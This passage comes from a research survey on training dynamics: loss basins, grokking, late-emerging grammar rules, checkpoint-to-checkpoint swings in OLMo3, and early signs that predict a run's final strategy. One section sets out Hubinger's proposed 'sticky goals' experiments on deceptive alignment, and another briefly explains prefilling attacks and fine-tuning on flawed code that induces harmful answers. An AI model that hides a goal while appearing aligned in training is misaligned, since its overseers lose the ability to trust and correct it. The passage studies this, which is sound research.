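The two networks look equally good on clean pictures, but the other rows show that one still follows the box almost everywhere and the other ignores it. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, where some networks still used the box considerably. Further tests showed that both extra terms were necessary. One creates a barrier, which makes the new network different from the old one, and the other makes it different in the desired way. Similarly, a developer who found a barrier between two models couldn't tell from the barrier alone which of them used the shortcut.

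These experiments are cleaner than the ones with BERT, but they address a slightly different question. Their networks followed different rules because they had trained on different data, whereas the BERT models differed only in their seeds. The conjecture is also hard to test on natural photographs. Even if two networks with a barrier between them respond alike to every change that researchers try, they might respond differently to a change nobody has tried.

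### Fine-tuned image models that share a basin

Before the BERT results, fine-tuning seemed to lead every run to the same basin. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned image networks pre-trained on ImageNet on chest X-rays and on collections of photos, clip art and quick drawings. They generally found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, and some mixtures of the two performed slightly better than either copy. Two networks trained from scratch on the same tasks did have a barrier between them, even if they started from identical random weights.

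The fine-tuned copies also made similar mistakes and had similar internal features. On clip art, the distance between their weights was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. On X-rays, the two distances differed much less, at 200 and 255, but only the networks trained from scratch had a barrier between them.

Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that pre-training guides a network into a basin and that the network stays there during fine-tuning. They also think the network enters this basin before pre-training ends, because fine-tuning from a somewhat earlier checkpoint can work as well as fine-tuning from the last one. If that applied to BERT, all 100 models would share one basin, so differences between basins couldn't explain any of the variation on HANS.

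The contrast may be partly due to Neyshabur and colleagues comparing only a few runs on each task. If image models split 88 to 12 as the BERT models did, two runs picked at random would land in the same basin about 79% of the time, and a small comparison could easily miss the second basin. With a split like the one on CoLA, a small comparison would almost certainly miss it.

One explanation from Juneja and colleagues is that language tasks may allow more varied solutions than image classification, because understanding a sentence requires a single structure that covers all of it, while image classifiers may need only local textures and curves. They also point out that image classifiers are nearly linear early in training, so if a run's basin is determined in that period, there may be only one it can reach. They think pre-training leaves a language model with a small set of likely basins instead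 of a single one.

### Barriers between identical networks

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a loss barrier between them. For example, a small network can compute the absolute value of its input by adding the outputs of two neurons, each of which passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. One neuron first multiplies the input by 1 and the other by −1. Swapping the two neurons changes the weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) but leaves every output the same. Halfway between these two networks, both weights are zero and the output is always zero, so the loss rises sharply along the line between them.

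Larger networks have a vast number of such copies. A single layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and each gives the same outputs as long as the connections to the next layer move with the neurons. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that differences in neuron order account for nearly all barriers, so independently trained networks would usually have no barrier between them once the order of their neurons was matched.

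In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed three algorithms for finding such an order and used them to remove the barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. They argue that loss surfaces often contain nearly a single basin after this reordering, though they also give a counterexample. Success depends on the network's width and how long it has trained.

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish two claims that people had been making. The weak version lets each pair of networks have its own reordering. The strong version requires one reordering per network that removes the barriers to all the others at once, and only this would mean that the networks share a single basin. Almost all the existing evidence was for the weak version. An experiment in *C²M³* (2024) shows how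 the weak version can hold without the strong one. When *Git Re-Basin* matched network A to B, then to C, then back to A, the network ended up in a different basin from the one it started in.

Sharma and colleagues also found an intermediate case, in which one reordering could match two runs at every stage of training, leaving only low barriers between the half-trained networks and between the finished ones. But a reordering computed from the untrained networks didn't reduce the barrier between the finished ones. It seems that the correspondence between two runs exists from early on but can be found only after some training.

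Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its answers, so it can't explain why the two BERT clusters have different HANS scores. Some of the barriers could come from neuron order alone, though, in which case they would be irrelevant to those scores and wouldn't be evidence of different strategies. Juneja and colleagues checked for this by applying the *Git Re-Basin* methods to the neurons in BERT's attention heads (the parts that combine information from different words). The best match was the order the neurons were already in. They conclude that the basins are probably separate even after reordering, though they may have missed a better arrangement.

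This check is weaker than it looks because all the models started from the same pre-trained weights. Each neuron's closest match was therefore probably still in the same position, so an algorithm that looks for the closest match would likely leave the neurons in place whatever caused the barriers. Sharma and colleagues refuse on principle to treat a failed search as evidence that no suitable order exists. The image experiments give some independent support, since Lubana and colleagues still found a barrier between networks with and without the shortcut after matching their neurons. Reordering did not help with Kwok and colleagues' perturbed copies either.

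### Different rules without a barrier

The absence of a barrier is even weaker evidence that two networks follow the same rule. Lubana and colleagues say that their conjecture doesn't work in reverse. In a linear model, any mixture of two perfect solutions is also a perfect solution, even if one relies on the background of a picture and the other on the object. Their analysis of the simplified network suggests that two mechanisms can be joined without a barrier when they are similarly complex. A developer might be worried about exactly this case, where a shortcut and the correct rule are equally simple.

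The BERT models show signs of this. Along the line between two models from the bottom of the HANS ranking, the loss on HANS fell considerably towards the middle, while the loss on MNLI showed no barrier. Accuracy improved less consistently (loss also depends on how confident a model is), but behaviour on HANS clearly varies within a basin.

A change to the fine-tuning method gives stronger evidence. Juneja and colleagues trained a set of models in two stages, first only the small classifier on top of BERT and then the whole network. The first stage has a single best solution, so all the runs should start the second stage from nearly the same place. The gaps between the finished models shrank greatly and the strong clustering disappeared, but the distribution of scores on the overlap pairs shifted only slightly. This suggests that separate basins were not the main cause of the variation in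 strategy, since removing them did not remove much of it.

Juneja and colleagues easily found a curved path between a shortcut model and a better one along which the loss on familiar data hardly changed. Performance on the overlap pairs got worse along this path, with peaks in the HANS loss. On the straight line between the two models, by contrast, the MNLI loss rose in the middle and the HANS loss had no matching rise. The region of low loss around a good model therefore contains many models that rely on the shortcut, yet training somehow finds good ones. The loss on familiar data also needn't stop a network from moving from one rule to another during training, as long as the updates follow a curve of this kind.

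## Strategies that change late in training

Low-loss routes from one rule to another matter because training sometimes takes them. Some networks change how they treat unfamiliar inputs long after their accuracy on familiar ones has levelled off. This happens in small networks that learn arithmetic and in language models with 32 billion weights. In these runs, predictions about later checkpoints based on an early one would often have been wrong.

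### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables like a multiplication table. One table was for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers return to 0 after 96, as hours wrap round on a clock. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not show that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on half of the table and had to predict the other half.

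The network got nearly all of the training half right within 1,000 steps. On the hidden half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues call this late improvement grokking. The network had first memorised the entries it was shown, then learned a rule that covers the whole table. The two strategies give different answers only on the hidden entries, so in this task an ordinary test set also serves as a diagnostic set.

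The length of the delay depends on the setup. When networks trained on 25% to 30% of a table of ways to combine permutations of five objects, removing a further 1% of the data made them take 40% to 50% longer to generalise. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose almost together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other methods. For one formula, no network generalised in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

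Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok*, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, attributes both results to the size of the initial weights. A long delay before generalisation therefore depends on the training setup, and many runs won't have one.

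### What happens during the delay

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113. It had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its finished algorithm treats the numbers as rotations:

1. Turn *a* and *b* into the angles *wa* and *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and store the sine and cosine of each.
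2. Combine them with identities from trigonometry, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.
4. Add the results for five different values of *k*. The correct answer scores highly for all five, while wrong answers tend to cancel out.

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could use two losses to measure how much of the algorithm was already present at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's loss after removing everything from its output except the waves at those frequencies, so it measures how well the general algorithm works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those waves, so it measures how well the network can do from memory.

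| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss | What the network is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High | Memorising the training pairs |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High | Forming the general algorithm |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly | Removing the memorised answers |

The general algorithm therefore formed well before the test scores improved. Test accuracy alone at epoch 9,000 would have suggested that the network was still just memorising. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the lag to interference from the memorised answers, which act as noise that hides the general algorithm until it is strong enough to overcome them.

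Weight decay appears to cause the change, because the general algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does. These networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. The million-step division run had no weight decay, so something else, perhaps noise from random batches, must have had the same effect. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the process as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and estimates the strength of each from how strongly it favours the correct answer.

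According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this theory also correctly predicted semi-grokking, in which late generalisation is only partial, and ungrokking, in which a network that already generalises goes back to memorising.

Restricted and excluded loss wouldn't have helped anyone watching the original run, because both depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network. They also say they have no way to predict when the jump will come. Other researchers have tried to forecast grokking from the early loss curve.

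### Grammar that arrives late

A similar delay occurs when a network moves from one general rule to another. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used the task of turning statements into questions, on which Zhao and colleagues later found that runs split into two groups. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

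Murty and colleagues trained models from ten random seeds for 300,000 steps. After accuracy on familiar sentences stopped improving, average accuracy on sentences that distinguish the two rules rose from under 40% to nearly 90% by the end of training. On a second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present, it rose from under 50% to nearly 80%.

Earlier researchers had stopped training when accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off. They reported scores below 20% on the distinguishing sentences and concluded that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, don't learn the hierarchical rule. Murty and colleagues attribute the low scores mostly to stopping too soon, though some of the earlier networks also had too few or too many layers. In their own experiments, networks of intermediate depth succeeded with most seeds, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely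 or never did.

They also looked for an internal property that distinguishes the successful networks. Neither the size of the weights nor how narrowly the networks focused their attention on particular words did so. How closely a tree-shaped calculation could reproduce a network's internal workings was a better guide, and it was highest in networks of the depth that generalised best. But the best-matching trees came to resemble correct grammar in all the networks, including those that never learned to form the unfamiliar questions. Finding a grammatical structure inside a checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the network will use it.

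### Runs that keep changing their minds

Average scores can make a late change look smoother than it is in any one run. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained models on the same question task with 50 random seeds and tested each model every 2,000 steps. Accuracy on familiar questions was stable in every run, but accuracy on the distinguishing sentences swung up and down throughout training in some runs.

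They measured the swings with total variation, the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc<sub>t</sub> − Acc<sub>t−1</sub>|

where T is the set of checkpoints. A run that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints has a total variation of about 0.7 percentage points. One that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 60 points, although its average accuracy is the same. The measure therefore separates a single late change from constant switching.

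All the stable runs ended near 100% or 0%, so they applied one of the two rules everywhere. The training data influenced which rule a run learned and whether it settled. Besides the questions, the networks had to copy statements, some of which had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Without such statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When they dominated, most runs learned it. Mixtures of different sentence types produced more unstable runs.

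The outcome also depended on how many distinct sentence structures appeared among the statements to copy. With fewer than 5, the networks memorised the structures and stayed stable. With 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

Qin and colleagues argue that networks learn the syntactic rule late because training examples that favour different rules compete. Without that competition, a network learns one rule straight away. If this is right, a developer could make a network settle on a rule earlier by changing the data mix, although it might be the wrong rule. The networks were all small and used a vocabulary of only 72 words, so the boundaries between stable and unstable data mixes won't carry over to ordinary language models.

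### In-context learning that fades

Late changes don't always lead to the more flexible strategy. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built data that a network could predict either from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning, or from associations stored in its weights.

Singh and colleagues found, across a range of model sizes and datasets, that in-context learning appeared first, then faded as the networks came to rely on stored associations. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it didn't reveal the change. They point out that this may matter to developers who train small models for a very long time to make them cheaper to use. An early test would have detected in-context learning but wouldn't have shown that it would fade.

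### Swings in large language models

Newer evidence comes from large-scale pre-training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied saved checkpoints of two openly released language model families, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). It appeared as a blog post in May 2026 and as a preprint in September, and neither version lists a journal or conference that has accepted it.

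Wen and colleagues built six tests in which a tempting pattern leads to the wrong answer. They used only checkpoints from general pre-training, when the text came in random order. The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard formula recommends for their size, so undertraining doesn't explain the results.

| Test | Tempting pattern | What the correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
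| Flipped answer | Call a good review "positive" | Follow the prompt's examples, which swap the labels |
| Repetitive answer | Repeat the answer that all the examples share | Solve the new problem |
| Successive answer | Continue the sequence 1, 2, 3 | Do the sum |
| Truthy answer | Choose what sounds true | Choose what is true |
| Intuitive answer | Give the quick answer to a trick question | Work through the problem |
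| Multi-hop persona | Treat biographical facts as unconnected | Recognise the person and answer further questions about them |

In one version of the successive-answer test, the prompt contains arithmetic problems whose correct answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the fourth problem is 68 − 60, a model that follows the sequence answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The test had 494 questions, so chance would typically move the score by only about two points.

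The other tests also showed swings. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B could name Adolf Hitler about 90% of the time from a list of harmless-looking facts, but its accuracy on follow-up questions varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. There were only five questions per person, so a change on one could move the score by 20 points. The smaller OLMo3 model more often stayed with the tempting pattern throughout.

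Fine-tuning also gave different results from different checkpoints. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on code with security flaws, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

Most of these tests use an ambiguous prompt, so they show which way of reading a prompt the model favours at that point in training. This is a little different from the choice between syntax and the overlap rule. A model could change this preference without losing the ability to do the sum.

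### Checks on the swings

Wen and colleagues tried to rule out several less interesting explanations:

- **Noisy testing.** Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable across the same pre-training runs.
- **A misleading score.** Accuracy can jump when a model's preference between two answers changes only slightly. The swings also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers.
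- **Instability from step to step.** One more training step hardly changed the probabilities, even with a small batch and a large learning rate.
- **Movement around a stable average.** Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

The check on ordinary datasets is convincing. The probability check is less convincing, because probabilities can also change a lot when a model's internal preference between two answers changes only modestly. It shows that the swings aren't an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong, but it doesn't show how much changed inside the model.

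The single-step check rules out only very fast changes. The drop from 81% to 0% happened over 20 billion tokens, and small effects could have built up over many steps. In the *Hidden Sensitivity* experiments, a tiny change to the weights led to different answers after 200 steps, which a one-step test could have missed. Averaging checkpoints helped somewhat, so part of the movement may be oscillation around a stable centre.

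These results also come from only four pre-training runs, one for each model. The study's four seeds varied the examples in the prompts, so we don't know whether another run of OLMo3-32B would swing at the same points.

### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits for general solutions compete with simpler ones that formed early in training. A model has limited capacity, and recent training data may determine which circuits control its answers. This would explain why larger models follow the tempting patterns less often, but still follow them on harder tasks.

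To test the role of data, researchers continued training one OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three selections of its pre-training text. With randomly chosen text, the score on the arithmetic test kept rising and falling. With text from periods when the original run had moved towards one strategy, either following the tempting pattern or doing the sums, the model settled on that strategy. Recent data can therefore change the model's behaviour even after extensive pre-training, at least on this one test.

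The experiment doesn't show that circuits compete, because nobody measured the circuits. In their blog post, Wen and colleagues described the models as switching between "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits". The September abstract omits that phrase and says only that the data "may decide" which circuits win.

The low correlations between datasets are also evidence against the whole model switching from one mode to another. Across checkpoints, success with swapped labels on one collection of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 with success on another, and the correlation between film reviews and topic classification was below 0.1. Results on paraphrased versions of the same reviews were strongly correlated, and correlations were generally higher in larger models. A developer would learn little from one such test about how a checkpoint behaves on a different task.

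Internal measures didn't reliably predict generalisation. Wen and colleagues tried several that estimate the complexity of a network's solution from its activations or gradients. The average correlations with generalisation were between 0.35 and 0.56, but Wen and colleagues had chosen the best layer for each measure, and even a random measure reached 0.4 when its best layer was chosen the same way.

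### Two checkpoints after post-training

The swings would matter less if later training erased them. To test this, Wen and colleagues took two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly. They gave both the same post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a usable assistant.

| Test after post-training | 4.5 trillion tokens | 4.9 trillion tokens |
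|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA), after training on mathematics | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| Resistance to prefilling attacks, after general training | 53% | 21% |

In a prefilling attack, someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The earlier checkpoint did better on both tests, and also beat the final checkpoints from pre-training and from mid-training, the stage that follows it. Further pre-training had improved performance on familiar tasks but not on either test.

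The comparison suggests that post-training can preserve a difference between checkpoints that further pre-training might soon have reversed. But the researchers picked the two checkpoints because they were extremes on the toy tests, and tried only a few others nearby. That is too few to tell how reliably the toy tests predict a model's behaviour after post-training, and some of the 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint's advantage may be due to luck.

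### Did the strategy really change?

A network's behaviour may change late in training because the network replaced one strategy with another, or because it contained circuits for both all along and the balance between them changed. In either case, the final strategy may have been determined early, since early training can make a later change certain.

Researchers need to look for both circuits at checkpoints before and after the change to tell whether one replaced the other or the balance between them shifted. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) did this for the question task in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*. Their networks had 48 attention heads, and they searched for sets of heads to switch off, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. They ran separate searches for a subnetwork that follows the hierarchical rule and one that follows the linear rule.

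At step 15,000, the full network scored 30% on the distinguishing sentences. It scored 100% with some heads turned off, and 0% with others turned off, while still answering all the familiar questions correctly. The linear subnetwork could be found from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full network scored only 5%. Both could still be found for most of training, especially its last two-thirds, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule.

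This supports the explanation that the balance between the two subnetworks changes during training. A score near zero also needn't mean that a run has settled on the linear rule, because the network that scored 5% later moved away from that rule. The subnetworks depend on what the network has learned, though the full network may not use them in the same form. The search for the hierarchical subnetwork used 100 of the distinguishing sentences, which raises the possibility that the searches themselves created the two behaviours, but two results count against this. Ahuja and colleagues found no such subnetworks in untrained networks. They also couldn't find a linear subnetwork in networks trained with 10,000 extra examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, even after trying 128 search settings.

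Grokking on modular addition looks more like replacement. The memorising and general solutions coexist for thousands of epochs, but training eventually removes the memorising one. The outcome may also have been settled early, since all five seeds in Nanda and colleagues' main comparison grokked. In that case, the training setup, including weight decay throughout the run, determined the final strategy. Turning weight decay off after the first thousand epochs might have prevented the change.

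For OLMo3-32B, a change in the balance between strategies seems more likely than the replacement of one by another. The model's score fell and recovered within 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of its training up to then, which is probably too little to destroy and rebuild a circuit for arithmetic. Its stable scores on ordinary tests also support this interpretation. A search for subnetworks at 2.17, 2.19 and 2.21 trillion tokens could test it directly. Finding a subnetwork at the middle checkpoint that still did the sums would show that the ability had survived.

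One can test whether an outcome is settled in advance by training copies of a checkpoint from before the change, as in instability analysis, but scoring the copies on a diagnostic set as they train. If all the copies of OLMo3-32B made at 2.17 trillion tokens failed near 2.19 trillion, the checkpoint already determined the failure. If they failed at different times, or some never failed, the later data caused it. The experiment with selected text is a partial version of this test, and it shows that the choice of later data could still change that checkpoint's behaviour.

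### How a stable run can still swing

Instability analysis could classify a run like this as stable, because it measures error on familiar data, where the swings have little effect. One copy of the network could rely mainly on the sequence and the other on the sums, with no error barrier between them.

The swings that Wen and colleagues saw may have stayed within one basin, though they didn't measure loss barriers. Averaging checkpoints across a high barrier would usually ruin the result, but their averaged checkpoints did somewhat better on the arithmetic test than the swinging ones.

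The final strategy can therefore depend on when training stops, so the notation S(W<sub>k</sub>, *u*, D) would need the stopping step as another input. If OLMo3-32B's pre-training had ended at 2.19 trillion tokens instead of 2.17 trillion, the finished model could have had almost the same loss but a completely different score on the arithmetic test. To call such a run settled, a developer would need diagnostic scores that stay the same both across copies and over a long series of checkpoints.

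### Testing whether goals are sticky

In *Sticky goals*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed an experiment to test whether a goal that a model acquires early survives training on something else. His concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training only because this serves a different goal of its own. Training might replace the original goal with the intended one, or it might teach the model to pursue the intended goal as a means to the original.

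One version of the experiment uses the video game Minecraft:

1. Train an agent to build houses out of diamonds in one particular area.
2. Lock it out of the area and reward it for collecting as many diamonds as possible.
3. Let it back in, stop the rewards, and see what it does.
4. Repeat the second and third steps.

An agent that wants diamonds and an agent that wants diamonds for houses should behave alike in the second step. They should differ in the third, where only the agent that kept its original goal has a reason to build. Hubinger suggests that the experimenter may need to stop the agent from collecting diamonds in that step, since it might otherwise never build.

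In a second version, the researchers would fine-tune a language model to imitate users of 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, then train it to write comments that another model can't tell from those on a Reddit politics forum. They would then look for situations in which it goes back to writing like a 4chan user but the original pre-trained model wouldn't write that way.

The proposal reports no results. In the comments, one reader offered to bet at 10 to 1 that the Minecraft agent would mostly not build houses in the third step. Another expected the experiment to fail because such an agent wouldn't be good enough at planning to treat diamonds as a means to an end. The comments also discuss the need for a control showing that at least something from the earlier training can survive the later training. Otherwise, an agent that builds no houses might just have forgotten how. Hubinger also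 notes that goals may fail to persist because nothing about training is path-dependent.

The results from grammar and pre-training suggest adding tests at many checkpoints, because the agent's original behaviour might disappear at one and return at the next. They also suggest searching for a subnetwork that still builds houses, since a goal could remain in the weights after it stops affecting behaviour.

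The learning rate affected whether Lubana and colleagues' networks kept using the box after fine-tuning on clean pictures. A shortcut in an image classifier is very different from a goal, but the learning rate could also affect whether the Minecraft agent keeps its goal, so the experiment would need to try several learning rates.

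## Predicting the final strategy from an early checkpoint

Testing a checkpoint shows how a model behaves now, but a developer who wants to stop a bad run early also needs to know how the model will behave at the end of training. The third claim in the chain is that an early checkpoint shows this. Researchers have looked for signs in a run's loss, its answers, its internal activations and its response to a little extra training. Several of these signs predict the final strategy better than chance, but most of the good ones come from later checkpoints.

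### What a forecast can use

The table lists the possible signs in order of how much they require, starting with the least. Sibling runs share the same setup but use different seeds.

| Sign | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Only the training log | Runs with different strategies can have the same loss |
| Answers on a diagnostic set | Inputs on which known strategies disagree | The answers can swing between checkpoints |
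| Comparison with sibling runs | Other runs, usually finished ones | A developer with a single run has no siblings |
| Probe of internal activations | Access to the weights, and an idea of what to look for | A network may hold information that it never uses |
| Short trial fine-tuning | A copy of the checkpoint, extra training and suitable data | The trial may differ from the training the model gets later |

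Predicting the final strategy often requires combining signs. Juneja and colleagues needed 100 finished models to find the clusters where some runs seem to get stuck. A probe score also means little without the scores and final strategies of sibling runs.

### Ranking runs and warning of a change

Some forecasts predict which of several half-trained networks will generalise best. Others predict that a single run's behaviour is about to change. Suppose some measurement jumps in every run 500 steps before the network starts to generalise. It would be an excellent warning, but a developer couldn't use it to decide which of two runs to keep, because it jumps in both.

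If the runs have different learning rates, an early sign that ranks them correctly may only reflect the learning rate, which the developer already knows. The developer learns something new if the sign correctly ranks runs that differ only in their seed.

Either kind of forecast needs to be tested on held-out runs, which weren't used to choose the measurement or its threshold. Someone who tries dozens of measurements on ten runs will probably find one that fits by luck. Testing the same networks on new questions doesn't solve this, because it only shows that the measurement is reliable for those networks. For a warning, the test should also include runs in which the predicted event never happens, to show how often the warning is false.

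### Oscillations in the early loss

Forecasting is useful for grokking because generalisation takes so long to appear. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They wanted to predict which combinations would lead to generalisation, so they wouldn't have to train every network to the end.

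They took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow downward trend, and measured the strength of the remaining oscillations. They compared this strength with each network's accuracy on unseen sums after 10,000 steps. The two quantities formed similar patterns when plotted over all the combinations of settings, so the oscillations in the first 4% of training seemed to indicate later accuracy.

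The evidence for this is a visual match between two charts. Notsawo and colleagues give no error rate and no test on held-out runs. The runs also differed in their settings, and generalisation was most common with low learning rates and weak weight decay, so a forecast based on the settings alone might have done as well. The researchers also point out that a network that hasn't generalised by a chosen step might still do so later, so some of the runs counted as failures may only have needed more training.

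### Accuracy before memorisation

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, fine-tuned two language models, Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B, on mathematics problems with written solutions, and examined their answers to the training questions. By the end of training, many of the fine-tuned models could reproduce the solutions nearly word for word, and their accuracy on the training questions was a poor predictor of their accuracy on new ones.

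The researchers therefore measured how well a model did on each question before it memorised the solution. They counted a solution as memorised once the model found its exact wording likely enough. For one training question, let A<sub>m</sub> be the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct after epoch *m*, and let M<sub>m</sub> be the same share, but set to zero if the model has memorised the solution. The score after epoch *m* is

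min(max<sub>j≤m</sub> M<sub>j</sub>, A<sub>m</sub>)

Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time after the first epoch, using its own steps, and 100% of the time after the second, when it has memorised the solution. Its score is 70%, but would be zero if it had always been wrong before memorising the solution.

Averaged over the training questions, this score explained between 88% and 97% of the variation in accuracy on new questions across checkpoints and runs, depending on the model and the dataset. In a comparison with three older measures, the score's correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy reached 0.98 in absolute value, while none of the older measures exceeded 0.72. The score depends on a threshold for what counts as memorised, but a threshold chosen on one to three runs also worked on held-out runs.

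However, the score after a given epoch matches test accuracy after the same epoch, so it mainly measures current generalisation without a test set. It could predict later accuracy once a model has memorised most of the questions, because the score can barely rise after that. Kang and colleagues don't report how well the score after one epoch predicts accuracy after six. Their runs also differed in learning rate, length and amount of data, rather than in seed.

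The new questions resembled the training questions, so most of the study concerns in-distribution accuracy. In one experiment that bears more directly on strategy, the researchers made the models begin their answers to training questions with a stock phrase, such as "First" or "We know that", that didn't match the memorised solution. Accuracy fell sharply, especially on questions with low scores. The models seem to have been reciting solutions to these questions, whereas they could work out the answers to high-scoring ones another way.

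### The 278 runs with similar losses

Testing whether a sign can rank runs that differ only in their seed requires many such runs, and Yang and Park pre-trained 278 such networks. Despite similar losses, the networks scored between 0.07 and 0.50 on angles between cities from different regions after fine-tuning. Guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Most of the networks (216) never scored above 0.205, which the researchers treat as a failure to generalise. Another 47 scored up to 0.30, and the 15 good runs (5.4%) scored higher.

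Simple measurements didn't distinguish the good runs from the bad ones. In a sample of 47 runs, the loss over the first 5,000 steps looked the same for both groups. Errors on one of the pre-training tasks didn't distinguish the groups at any of the 42 checkpoints measured in all 278 runs. Testing behaviour directly didn't help either, because every network performed at chance on the angle task before fine-tuning.

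The researchers also tested whether the initial weights or the data order alone makes a run good. They took ten seeds and trained a network from each seed's initial weights with each of the other nine seeds' data orders, for 90 new runs. Only two reached the good range. A seed's original score had a correlation of −0.12 with the average score of its initial weights under the other data orders, and 0.02 with the average score of its data order under the other initial weights. The best of the ten seeds had originally scored 0.41, but its initial weights averaged only 0.15 with the other data orders.

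With ten seeds, these correlations could miss a moderate effect, but they provide no evidence that someone could pick a good run from its weights at step 0. Yang and Park conclude that initial weights and data order matter in combination. Alternatively, any change at the start may produce a new random outcome, since Jordan and Kwok's group each found that changing a single weight was enough to make runs diverge. Repeating a good combination with a tiny change to the weights would test this.

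### Screening finished networks

Yang and Park learned more from a probe, a linear formula that predicts the correct angle from a network's activations. They gave each pre-trained network angle questions up to the equals sign, recorded its activations there, and fitted the probe using only questions about cities within one region. The probe score is how closely the predicted angles follow the true ones on other questions of that kind. A high score means that the answer is easy to extract from the activations even before the network has trained on the task.

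Suppose a developer can keep only 27 of the 278 networks, about a tenth:

| How the developer picks | Good runs kept | Share of picks that are good | Good runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.5 on average | 5% | 13.5 |
| Lowest pre-training loss | 2 | 7% | 13 |
| Highest probe score | 7 | 26% | 8 |

Loss correlates with generalisation across all runs (−0.41), but this doesn't help find the best ones. The probe keeps nearly five times as many good runs as chance would, but it misses more than half of the good runs.

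The seven good runs are unlikely to be due to luck (probability about 1 in 2,000). The probe's advantage over the loss is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference between their shares of good runs extends from −4 to 41 percentage points.

Both signs come from networks that have finished pre-training, by which point screening saves very little compute. Fine-tuning takes about 33,000 steps and pre-training 656,000, so fine-tuning all 278 networks would take about as many steps as pre-training 14 more. A developer who had already pre-trained all 278 could fine-tune every one and keep the best.

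Other measures of the networks' internal maps, including the number of dimensions the map uses and the distance between the two groups of cities, predicted later generalisation less well than the probe did. None had a correlation with it above 0.16 in absolute value. Yang and Park say they found no formula that reliably predicts how well a pre-trained network will fine-tune.

### When the ranking settled

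One of their experiments did use unfinished networks. To remove the remaining differences in loss, the researchers took 266 of the runs and found the first checkpoint at which each reached a common loss. They fine-tuned these checkpoints for half the usual time, and the results had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the fully pre-trained networks. The runs that did well after full pre-training were mostly ahead at these checkpoints too.

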